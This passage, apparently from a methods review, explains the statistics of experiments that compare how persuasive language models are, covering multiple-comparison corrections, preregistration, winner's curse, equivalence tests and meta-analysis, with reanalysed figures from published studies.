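Inaccurate predictions can still make an estimate more precise if researchers combine them with real answers. One method is **prediction-powered inference**, which Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, summarise as

estimate = average prediction for a large group + average error among real participants

Suppose a simulator predicts an average attitude of 64 for 100,000 people whose characteristics are known. For 1,000 similar people who take part in the experiment, it predicts 63, but their actual average is 58. Its predictions for the participants are 5 points too high on average, so the estimate for the larger group is 64 − 5, or 59. The participants' real answers correct the simulator's bias, and the larger group corrects for the possibility that the 1,000 participants happened to be slightly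 harder to persuade.

The basic method makes the result less precise when the simulator is poor. If predictions and answers have the same variance, the method improves precision only when their correlation is above 0.5. Arbour and colleagues ran two survey experiments to test simulations of real people based on their answers to 500 earlier questions. In one experiment, the correlation was about 0.13, and the basic method raised the variance by 36%.

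Giving the predictions less weight solves this problem. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². This is the same factor as for baseline attitudes, except that ρ is now the correlation between predictions and answers. Arbour and colleagues therefore recommend adding the prediction to the regression as a covariate. In the experiment where the basic method raised the variance by 36%, adding the prediction as a covariate lowered it by 2%.

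So far the savings are modest:

- Across 83 survey outcomes, Wei and Zhu found that conventional statistical predictions were worth 7% to 12% more respondents when estimating averages. Predictions by language models were worth less.
- De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined predictions from several models and reduced the required sample by up to 20%.
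- In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues gained the equivalent of up to 15% more participants, but a simple regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well.

Researchers who already measure baseline attitudes can expect a simulator to help less, because those attitudes already capture much of what it predicts correctly. In an experiment on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues cut the variance by 15.5% using people's earlier behaviour alone and by 16.4% after adding a language model's prediction. Even if a simulator explained a tenth of the variance left after adjusting for baseline attitudes, the sample needed in the first example would fall only from 1,030 to about 930 people per arm.

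## Multiple comparisons and preregistration

The sample sizes above are for one comparison at a time. An experiment with 19 models allows 171 pairwise comparisons (19 × 18 ÷ 2). A researcher who tests them all at the 5% threshold should expect about 8.6 significant differences even if all 19 models are equally persuasive. The chance of at least one significant difference is about 90%. It would be almost 100% if the tests were independent, but they overlap, because each model takes part in 18 of them.

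The number of possible comparisons grows quickly when an experiment varies more than the model. The last of the 2025 conversation experiments combined four models, eight prompts, and two ways of choosing replies, each with and without personalization. That makes 128 conditions and 8,128 possible pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 400 false positives if none of these features mattered. Nobody ran all those tests, but a reader who sees one striking difference needs to know how many others the researchers could have reported instead.

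### Two kinds of error rate

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 19 equally persuasive models and no correction, it is about 90% if every pair is compared and about 40% if one reference model is compared with each of the other 18. Corrections are usually designed to reduce the rate to 5%.

The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If researchers hold it at 5% and declare 100 pairs of models different, about five of those results will typically be false positives.

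Controlling the family-wise error rate is appropriate when a single false positive would invalidate the conclusion, such as a public statement that a particular model is more dangerous than others. The false discovery rate is better suited to screening, where a later experiment will retest any promising results.

### Five corrections and the questions they fit

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 171 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/171, or about 0.0003, so the estimate has to lie more than 3.62 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The method works for any set of tests, however much they overlap.

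**Holm** gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and detects all the differences Bonferroni does, sometimes more. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Bonferroni is simpler for planning a sample or calculating confidence intervals.

**Tukey's method** compares every model with every other. It sets the threshold so that, if the models were equally persuasive, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would rarely cross it by chance. Every other gap is smaller, so none can cross the threshold unless this one does. For 19 models the threshold is 3.51 standard errors, slightly lower than Bonferroni's because Tukey's method accounts for the overlap between tests.

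**Dunnett's test** compares every model with one reference, such as a developer's current product. With 18 comparisons and arms of equal size, the threshold for significance is 2.88 standard errors.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a threshold of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The last p-value at or below its threshold, and all those before it, count as significant. The proof that the procedure controls this rate assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is only approximately true of pairwise comparisons.

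The comparison of GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o shows how the methods differ. Here are its six p-values with the threshold each would have to meet (calculated from the published comparisons):

| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older GPT-4o | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Newer GPT-4o and Grok-3 | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
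| GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Grok-3 and older GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The choice of method changes the significance of only one result, GPT-4.5's lead over Grok-3. This lead of 2.43 standard errors is significant with Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg but not with Bonferroni or Tukey's test, which requires 2.57 for four models. Researchers who can choose a method after seeing these numbers can therefore choose whether to report the lead as significant.

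With more models, the choice matters more. The first conversation study compared 13 models, which makes 78 pairs. With the same rough standard deviation as before, the number of significant pairs is:

| Method | Significant pairs out of 78 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 55 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 53 |
| Holm | 45 |
| Tukey | 44 |
| Bonferroni | 41 |

Most pairwise differences remain significant after every correction because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. The differences that lose significance are mainly between closely ranked models. For example, the lead of Llama 3.1 405B over Qwen1.5-32B (p = 0.02) remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction but not after the others.

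### What correction costs

A stricter threshold requires more people for the same power. In the sample size formula, the corrected threshold replaces 1.96. With σ = 16, a true difference of 1 pp and 80% power, an experiment with 19 models would need:

| Comparisons | Correction | Threshold in standard errors | People per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pair | None | 1.96 | 4,000 | 76,000 |
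| 18 with one reference | Dunnett | 2.88 | 7,100 | 135,000 |
| 18 with one reference | Bonferroni | 2.99 | 7,500 | 143,000 |
| All 171 pairs | Tukey | 3.51 | 9,700 | 185,000 |
| All 171 pairs | Bonferroni | 3.62 | 10,200 | 194,000 |

Going from one comparison to 171 multiplies the required sample by about 2.5. The threshold for significance rises slowly as comparisons are added, so going from 18 to 171 increases the required sample by only about a third.

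With a fixed budget, correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power. With 4,000 people per model, a Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons cuts the power to detect a 1 pp difference from 80% to 42%. Correcting for all 171 pairs cuts it to 20%.

Researchers who need only comparisons with a reference model can recruit fewer people in total by making that model's arm larger. The square-root rule for control groups makes the reference arm 4.2 times as large as each of the other 18, which reduces the total under Bonferroni from 143,000 to about 103,000. If the researchers later decide to rank the other 18 models, they will lose this advantage, because arms of about 4,600 people will be too small.

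The option that requires the fewest participants is to make fewer comparisons. A team interested in only one pair of models needs 8,000 people in total and no correction for multiple comparisons, provided that it chose the pair before seeing the data.

### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that routine correction does more harm than good. He argued that it reduces false positives but causes researchers to miss real differences. He also objected that it treats chance as the default explanation for everything in the data, although scientists usually study things because they expect to find causes.

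Correction can also seem arbitrary. The newer GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.5, with a p-value of 0.004, is significant if the family of tests is the six pairs in that study, but not if it is all 171 pairs of 19 models. The evidence about these two models is the same either way, and the mathematics doesn't determine which family is right.

The personalization results support Rothman's side even better. Four of the 11 separate estimates by Hackenburg and colleagues were significant, but only one remains so after a Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. All 11 are consistent with one small effect, and the pooled estimate has a p-value below 0.001. A reader who saw only the 11 weak tests after correction might miss this pattern and conclude that personalization works only in that one setting.

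One reply is that readers rarely see a comparison picked at random, because the one in the headline is often there for having the largest difference. A p-value of 0.02 that would be fair evidence about a pair named beforehand is poor evidence about the most striking of 171 pairs. When the true difference between two models is close to zero, an uncorrected test will also often produce a confident claim about which is ahead, and that claim may be wrong. This answers another objection to correction, which is that no two different models are exactly equally persuasive, so a false positive in the strict sense cannot occur.

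Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) propose a different solution in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*. Instead of raising the threshold, they fit a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. The gap between two similar models shrinks by the factor

true variance/(true variance + error variance)

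where the true variance is the spread of real effects between models and the error variance is the squared standard error of one model's estimate.

In the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.98 pp between models of the same size. One of the small models, with about 350 readers and 30 messages, has a standard error of about 1.33 pp, so the shrinkage factor is 0.35. Suppose one small model leads another of the same size by 4 pp. The ordinary interval is 0.3 to 7.7 pp, so the lead is significant. After shrinkage, the estimate is 1.4 pp, with an interval from −0.8 to 3.6 pp.

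The largest models had about 2,400 readers each and a standard error of about 0.77 pp. A 4 pp lead for one of these models shrinks only to 2.5 pp, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.2, and remains significant. (These calculations are simplified and treat the 0.98 as exact.) The multilevel model therefore applies a stricter threshold to imprecise estimates than to precise ones, whereas Bonferroni applies the same threshold to both.

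The method's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the true spread. The published estimate is 0.98 pp, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.77 pp. The 4 pp lead between small models would shrink to almost nothing if the spread were 0.11 pp, and to 2.6 pp if it were 1.77 pp. The method also assumes that the models resemble one another. If one developer had trained its model specifically to persuade, pulling its estimate towards the average would understate how unusual that model is.

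The choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. A developer checking whether a new model needs safeguards may prefer a false alarm to a missed increase in persuasiveness, and strict correction makes missed increases more common. For a published ranking of 19 models, the case for Tukey's method or a multilevel model is much stronger, because readers will look first at whichever gaps stand out.

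### What the largest experiments did

Hackenburg and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction in the part of the 24-model study that tested whether seven features, such as message length, moral language and readability, predicted how persuasive a model was. Correcting for seven tests makes each interval 37% wider. Only one feature remained a reliable predictor: whether the model wrote coherent text that argued for the assigned position.

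The same study compares Claude 3 Opus with 23 other models and with the human messages, using 95% intervals that are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. If there were no real differences, those 24 comparisons would produce 1.2 false positives on average. The researchers also chose Claude as the reference because it had scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo, which slightly biases the comparisons in Claude's favour.

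However, the main conclusion from these comparisons was that several smaller models performed about as well as Claude. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't protect against wrongly concluding that models perform equally well, because it makes non-significant results more likely. With a Bonferroni correction, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect between Claude and a small model would have risen from about 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points. More models would have looked tied with Claude, without any better evidence that they were.

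The p-values and 95% intervals for comparisons of models and prompts in the 19-model experiments are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. This makes no difference to the largest findings. Even a Bonferroni correction for a million tests would require a difference of 5.5 standard errors, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is more than twice that.

The prompt results are more mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared seven persuasion strategies with a plain instruction to be persuasive. When they averaged across the conversations in all three studies, five strategies differed significantly from the plain instruction, and all five differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. Repeating the comparisons within each of the four sets of conversations gives 28 tests, of which 15 are significant before correction and nine after it.

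One result that disappears is that the "norms" prompt, which told the model to emphasise that other people agree, did 0.91 pp worse than the plain instruction in the last study (p = 0.049). In the other three sets of conversations it did slightly better, and its average effect was 0.04 pp. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the variation between the four estimates (p = 0.12). Someone with only the last study might have reported that appeals to social norms make a model less persuasive.

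### What a preregistration should fix

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if researchers count every test they might have reported. A **preregistration** is a public, dated record of the hypotheses, sample size and analyses, made before anyone sees the data. Readers can use it to tell which tests were planned and which ones researchers chose after seeing the results.

A useful registration is specific. For a developer testing whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one, it might contain:

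| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary contrast | New model minus old model, averaged over the same eight prompts |
| Smallest difference of interest | 2 pp |
| Sample size | 1,350 people per model with a final answer, for 90% power |
| Stopping rule | No test until the last person has finished |
| Exclusions and dropouts | Exclude only people who fail a check before the conversation; in a second analysis, treat dropouts as unchanged |
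| Covariates | Attitude before the conversation, averaged over the same three questions |
| Correction | None for the primary contrast; Holm for the eight comparisons within prompts |

Each line of a preregistered plan removes a choice that could otherwise produce a false positive. Suppose two models are equally persuasive, but the researchers check the result after every 500 people per model and stop as soon as it is significant. With up to five checks, ending at 2,500 people per model, the chance of a false positive is 14% instead of 5%. A preregistered plan can permit all five checks and keep that chance at 5% by requiring a difference of at least 2.41 standard errors at each one.

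Choosing a subset after seeing the results is even more harmful. If researchers compare the two equally persuasive models separately on each of eight prompts, the chance of at least one significant difference is 34%. A paper could then report that the new model is more persuasive "when it tells stories", with an explanation that makes the result sound predicted.

Even honest researchers can favor a particular analysis because often several are reasonable, and it is easier to believe in the one that gave the result they hoped for. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the information prompt helps the newer GPT-4o more than the older one. The p-value was 0.056 among people who gave a final answer, and 0.122 when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds. Both analyses are defensible and the paper reports both, but a team that reported only one would have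 had a reason to prefer the one with the lower p-value.

Exclusions need particular care if they depend on what people do after the conversation. If one model bores people so that they answer carelessly, removing those people biases the comparison. Excluding people based on a check made before the conversation avoids this problem, because the model cannot affect the result.

Caffier and colleagues followed good practice in their donation study by simulating 1,000 datasets before the first experiment, which showed that 750 people would give about 85% power to detect a small interaction between author and personalization. They recruited 750, but only 725 finished, and they excluded 67 of those because their ratings followed a suspiciously uniform pattern. That left 658 people and reduced the power to about 80% (calculated from the published figures). Because everyone saw both human and AI appeals,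 the exclusions removed the same people from both sides of the comparison.

Caffier and colleagues compared individual conditions only when an overall test was significant, and used Tukey's correction for those comparisons. They also published a list of deviations from the registration. They analysed three outcomes (donations, reactions to the posts and ratings of persuasiveness), each with tests for author, personalization and their interaction. Tukey's correction covers the comparisons within one outcome but not the nine overall tests. Naming donations as the central outcome helps readers know which result to give the most weight.

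### Which analyses were registered

The two largest projects registered their main analyses and marked several others as unregistered or exploratory:

| Experiment | Analysis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 24 models | Trend in persuasion across model sizes | Registered |
| 24 models | Which features of the messages explain the trend | Not registered |
| 19 models | Trend across all models | Registered |
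| 19 models | Separate trends for uniformly trained and developer-trained models | Not registered |
| 19 models | Link between the number of factual claims and persuasion | Registered |
| 19 models | Whether the information prompt helps newer models more | Registered |
| 19 models | How much participants felt they had learned | Exploratory |

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from their 24-model study that larger models persuade better largely because they write coherent text and stay on topic. This is one of the study's two headline findings, but it comes from an analysis that was not preregistered. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the seven features they tested, but not for features they might have tested instead or other ways of scoring the same ones. The finding is plausible and should be tested in a preregistered analysis of new messages.

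The registered analysis of trends in the 19-model experiments combined all the models, and its plan included a method for choosing between a straight line and a curve. Hackenburg and colleagues then repeated the analysis separately for open models that they had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation and for models with their developers' own post-training. The trend was clear in the first group and uncertain in the second.

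The lack of registration matters little for the first group. Its slope is nearly nine standard errors from zero and close to the registered estimate for all models, so trying different analyses could not plausibly have produced it by chance. The evidence that the two groups' slopes differ is much weaker, because the difference is only about two standard errors from zero. Researchers could also have divided the models by family, release date or developer. With five independent ways to divide them, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 23% even if none of the divisions mattered. Nothing suggests that the team tried several divisions, but readers can't rule it out without a registration.

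This division also made sense because large models from commercial developers have usually had more post-training too, so the combined trend mixes the effects of size and post-training. Training the open models in the same way separates them. The unregistered analysis is therefore a better test of the effect of size than the registered one, and it would be a mistake to ignore it because it was unregistered. The contrast between the groups is best treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment.

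### What preregistration cannot fix

A registration is only useful if it is specific and someone reads it. For example, "We will compare the persuasiveness of 19 models" doesn't specify which of the 171 possible pairs will be tested. The registrations for the 19-model experiments are public, so readers can check the planned sample sizes and analyses against what the team reported.

Registering a plan does not make its assumptions correct. DiGiuseppe and Robison registered their study of warnings about chatbot bias, but participants' earlier answers predicted far less of the variation in their later answers than the researchers had assumed. Registration also does not make up for testing only a few issues, such as ten.

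Preregistration does not increase a study's power. With 100 people per model and σ = 16, a study has about a 14% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 pp, and correcting for several comparisons would lower that chance further. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests when they compared six models topic by topic, which was careful but further reduced the power of already weak tests. If the registered sample size is 100 per model, readers can at least see in advance that a non-significant result will provide almost no evidence about which model is more persuasive.

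## False winners and false ties in small studies

An experiment with too few people per model can make one of several equally persuasive models look like a clear winner. It can also miss a real difference between models, so that they appear tied.

### How chance picks a winner

Suppose 20 models all have a true persuasive effect of 10 pp, and 300 people talk to each. With σ = 16, the standard error of each model's average is 16/√300, or 0.92 pp. On average, the highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, and the lowest is equally far below. So the top model will score about 11.7 pp and the bottom one about 8.3 pp, a gap of 3.5 pp between equally persuasive models.

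The two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 conversation experiments differed by the same amount, but that comparison included more than 10,000 people. In the invented experiment, someone who tests only the top model against the bottom one will typically get a p-value of about 0.01. A correction for multiple comparisons usually stops researchers from calling the gap significant, but it doesn't change the estimates, so a chart will still show one model well ahead of the rest.

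An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the winner also misses the true value too often. It misses whenever the winner's estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that none of the 20 models' estimates is that much too high is 0.975²⁰, so the interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

If the researchers repeat the experiment with new people, they should expect the winner to fall back to 10 pp, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of winning again. Someone who sees the drop might think the developer has changed the model.

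Real differences between the models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose the true effects of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 1 pp, close to the estimated spread between models of the same size in the 24-model experiment. The top score will be about 2.5 pp above the average, but that model's true effect will be only about 1.4 pp above it.

### Exaggerated and reversed differences

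Selecting significant results has the same effect as selecting winners, even with only two models. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two measures of the resulting errors. The **exaggeration ratio** is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. A **sign error** is a significant estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose model A is truly 1 pp more persuasive than model B. With 300 people per model, the standard error of the difference is 1.31 pp, so only an estimate of at least 2.6 pp is significant. An accurate estimate of 1 pp can't be. The table shows what happens at different sample sizes, with σ = 16:

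| People per model | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 4.4 pp | 5.4 pp | 11% |
| 300 | 12% | 2.6 pp | 3.2 pp | 3% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 1.4 pp | 1.8 pp | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 0.7 pp | 1.1 pp | almost none |

With 300 people per model, the exaggeration ratio is 3.2. The ratio is much lower in the largest experiments. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 had a standard error of 0.44 pp, so if the true difference were 1 pp, significant estimates would be about 27% too large on average.

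These calculations require a guess at the true difference that comes from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate can make its power look much higher than it is. If a small study finds a significant difference of 3.2 pp and the researchers treat that as the truth, they will calculate a power of 69% instead of 12%. Gelman and Carlin recommend doing the calculation after collecting the data as well as before. For comparisons of advanced models, the published gaps of about 1 to 3 pp are a reasonable starting point.

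Gelman (2016), one of the inventors of the two measures, recommends them to other researchers in *More on my paper with John Carlin* but would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by a similar admission, because the original article recommends the calculations so forcefully. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the measures do not help researchers design a study or interpret its results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size instead.

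The criticism is convincing for planning. For a given significance threshold, power alone determines the exaggeration ratio, so a researcher who has already aimed for 80% power learns nothing new by calculating it. The measures are more useful to readers, who often see a small study only because its result was significant.

A minimum-effect test also guards against trivial differences. With 300 people per model, researchers would need an estimate of at least 3.1 pp to show that A is more than 1 pp better than B (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). If the true difference were exactly 1 pp, only one study in 20 would pass. But a study that passes still exaggerates the difference, because this test also selects large estimates.

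### Correcting for having picked the winner

One remedy is to fit a multilevel model, which shrinks the scores toward their average. The scores of the 20 identical language models vary about as much as chance alone would produce, so a multilevel model will usually estimate a true spread near zero and move every score back to about 10 pp. Shrinkage corrects the size of a lead, but if all the language models have equally large groups, it doesn't change their order, so the lucky model still ranks first by a very small margin.

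A second approach is to report the uncertainty in the ranks themselves. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) developed confidence sets for ranks. A simple version first tests every pair of models, correcting for multiple comparisons. A model can then rank no higher than third if two others are significantly better, and it cannot be last if another is significantly worse.

Applied to the four advanced models in study 3 of the 2025 conversation experiments, with Tukey's correction, this method gives:

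| Model | Possible ranks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 or 3 |
| Grok-3 | 2 to 4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 or 4 |

These sets are calculated from the published comparisons. First place is certain by this standard, but the order of the other three is not. In study 1, which compared 13 models, a similar calculation leaves six that could be the most persuasive. If 20 models are identical, the method correctly gives every model a possible rank of 1 to 20 in 95% of experiments.

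Researchers may care less about ranks than about how persuasive the winner is. The simplest correction widens the intervals of all 20 models until they probably all contain the true values. This takes 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the winner's interval extends 2.8 pp either side instead of 1.8 pp. In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed more precise methods that account for how close the other candidates came. The correction is small if the winner is far ahead, because luck probably did not decide which model won, and larger if the runner-up is close behind.

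The most transparent remedy is to test the winner again on new people and report only the second result. The new participants had no part in choosing the model, so the choice does not bias their average. With 1,000 new people, the standard error of the winner's average is 0.5 pp. The drawback is that the estimate does not use data from the first round.

### The most persuasive combination

Cross-fitting avoids some of that waste. Researchers divide their data into several parts, called folds. They use all the folds except one to predict which conditions are most persuasive, check the prediction on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have left out each fold once. They use every conversation both to choose conditions and to estimate how persuasive those conditions are, but they never test a choice on the conversations they used to make it.

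Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to estimate how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalization. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict attitude change from these features. They then picked the 500 held-out conversations with the largest predicted attitude change and measured their actual effect.

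The result was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. About 30% of the factual claims in the selected conversations were rated inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Simply reporting the best-scoring combination would have been much less reliable than cross-fitting, which removes the bias from selecting the highest score. Study 3 had 128 combinations, averaging about 140 conversations each. If all the combinations were equally persuasive and equally common, the best one would still score about 3.5 percentage points above the average by chance.

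It does not remove ordinary sampling error. With a standard deviation of 16, an average of 500 conversations has a margin of error of about 1.4 pp, before counting error in the control group. The 500 conversations may also come from more than one combination, because different forests make the predictions for different folds. The 15.9 pp is therefore good evidence that choosing the right features makes AI much more persuasive, but it does not measure how persuasive any single system is.

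### Showing that two models are equally persuasive

If the difference between two models has a p-value above 0.05, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a difference of 3 percentage points. The result therefore does not show that the models are equally persuasive.

Researchers can support a claim of equality with an **equivalence test**. They choose a margin in advance, such as 1 pp, and test whether the difference is smaller than that in both directions, using one one-sided test against −1 pp and another against +1 pp. Both tests must be significant at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely within the margin.

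None of the following differences from the 2025 conversation experiments is statistically significant, but only one pair passes the equivalence test (calculated from the published estimates, with the same rough standard deviations as before):

| Pair | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, study 1 | 0.27 pp | −0.3 to 0.8 | Yes |
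| Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat, study 1 | 0.02 pp | −1.0 to 1.0 | Borderline |
| Grok-3 and GPT-4o (August 2024), study 3 | 0.43 pp | −0.6 to 1.4 | No |

Llama and Qwen have almost identical scores, but the evidence that they are equivalent is weaker than the evidence that Llama and GPT-4o are, because far fewer people talked to Qwen.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than finding a difference of the same size. If two models are equally persuasive, researchers need about 4,400 people per model for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 pp. With 300 people per model, the 90% interval extends 2.1 pp either side of the estimated difference, so the study could not establish equivalence within 2 pp even if the two averages were identical.

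### A reward model that seemed to fail

Hackenburg and colleagues tested twice whether a reward model makes developer-trained models more persuasive. The effect was −0.08 pp (p = 0.864) in study 2 and +0.80 pp (p < 0.001) in study 3. Someone who saw only study 2 could easily have concluded that reward models have no effect on how persuasive developer-trained models are.

Study 2 had about 4,050 conversations, compared with about 17,800 in the larger study, so its standard error was about twice as large (0.49 pp vs. 0.24 pp). Weighting each study by its precision gives a pooled effect of 0.63 pp (interval 0.21 to 1.05). If that is the true effect, study 2 had a 25% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would have required nearly 20,000 conversations.

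Study 2 was still informative. Its 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.7 pp, so it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 1 pp. It also rules out an effect as large as the 2.32 pp that the reward model added to open-source models. The result is not evidence of no effect at all, since 0.63 pp lies inside the margin. Whether 0.63 pp matters depends on the use, but it is larger than the estimated effect of personalization.

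The results also do not establish that the reward model worked in study 3 but not in study 2. The two estimates differ by 0.88 pp, with a standard error of about 0.55 pp (p = 0.11). The reward model chose from at least 12 candidate replies in study 2 and from 20 in study 3, but this difference in design probably mattered little. If the quality of the replies follows a bell curve, the best of 20 is only about 15% further above the average than the best of 12.

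### Significant for one model but not for another

The results for individual models invite the same mistake. These are the gains from the reward model, calculated by subtracting the published effects:

| Model | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.29 pp | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | −0.15 pp | +0.27 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | +0.06 pp | +1.27 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | – | +0.98 pp |
| Grok-3 | – | +0.61 pp |

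The standard errors are roughly 0.9 pp in study 2 and 0.4 pp in study 3 (0.7 pp for Grok-3). Study 3 does not establish that the reward model helps GPT-4.5 more than the older GPT-4o, even though only the gain for GPT-4.5 is significant. The two gains differ by 1.0 pp with a standard error of about 0.6, so the p-value is again about 0.11.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, raises the same issue. Personalized GPT-4 beat human opponents who had no personal information, but that alone does not show that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Testing this requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

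The experiment was too small to make that comparison precisely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each comparison between GPT-4 and humans. If half of them debated GPT-4, each GPT-4 group had about 150 people, and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect between the two groups was about 0.32 standard deviations. That is about as large as personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans, which Dalmiere and colleagues converted to *d* = 0.33. The experiment could therefore reliably detect the effect of personalization only if personalization accounted for nearly all of that advantage.

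### Conversations and single messages

Low power is not always the best explanation when a study finds no difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from conversation, but the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a large one.

Argyle and colleagues ran two studies with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. They divided the participants in each study (1,862 and 1,819) into six groups of about 310. One group read a generic persuasive message and another read a message tailored to them. Two groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and used motivational interviewing, a technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change, with the other. The remaining two were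 control groups.

The researchers predicted that the generic message would be the least effective and motivational interviewing the most. Instead, the first three methods worked about equally well, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation added 2.94 pp to the effect of a single message with GPT-4o and 3.60 pp with GPT-4.5. Whether Argyle and colleagues could have missed a gain of that size depends on the standard deviation. If it is 16 points, as assumed so far, groups of 310 people could reliably detect only differences of 3.6 pp or more. But Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences above about 1.5 pp, and elsewhere in the paper they put the limit at 2 pp. Those limits imply a standard deviation of only about 7 to 9 points. If that is right, each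 study would almost certainly have detected a gain of 2.94 pp.

Low power is a more plausible explanation if the benefit of conversation is proportional to the static message's effect. The static messages in the later experiments moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 pp, and conversation increased those effects by about half. (Hackenburg and colleagues report a 41% increase for GPT-4o, but a gain of 2.94 pp over 6.1 pp is 48%.) The same proportional increase on a 3 pp effect would be about 1.5 pp. Each study by Argyle and colleagues would miss a gain of that size between a quarter and half of the time, and both would miss it between 5% and 25% of the time. So chance could explain the result, but it isn't the most likely explanation.

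The later conversations were longer, lasting nine minutes on average, while participants in the earlier studies spent at most a few minutes on the task. To isolate the effect of interaction, Argyle and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 made much the same arguments in its conversations as in its single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues let the conversations bring in more material, and found that models persuade better when they make more factual claims. If persuasion comes mostly from information, a conversation that repeats the arguments of a single message should add little. The weak results for motivational interviewing fit this explanation, since GPT-4 was told not to introduce new arguments.

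Other differences between the experiments, such as their models, countries and issues, are harder to assess. Argyle and colleagues always argued against people's existing views, but this probably doesn't explain their small effects, because people who initially disagreed moved further than average in the later experiments. An experiment could test the information explanation directly by varying the format and the number of factual claims separately.

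### What seven studies show about individual models

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which can make up for small samples. Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments published by May 2025 that compared language models directly with human persuaders. They found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 (interval −0.048 to 0.093), where *g* is the difference measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would run from about −1 to 2 points.

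This is reasonably strong evidence that the average difference across these comparisons was small. It does not show that models and humans are equally persuasive everywhere, because the estimates varied widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a new, similar study could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which means models would be clearly more persuasive than humans in some settings and clearly less persuasive in others.

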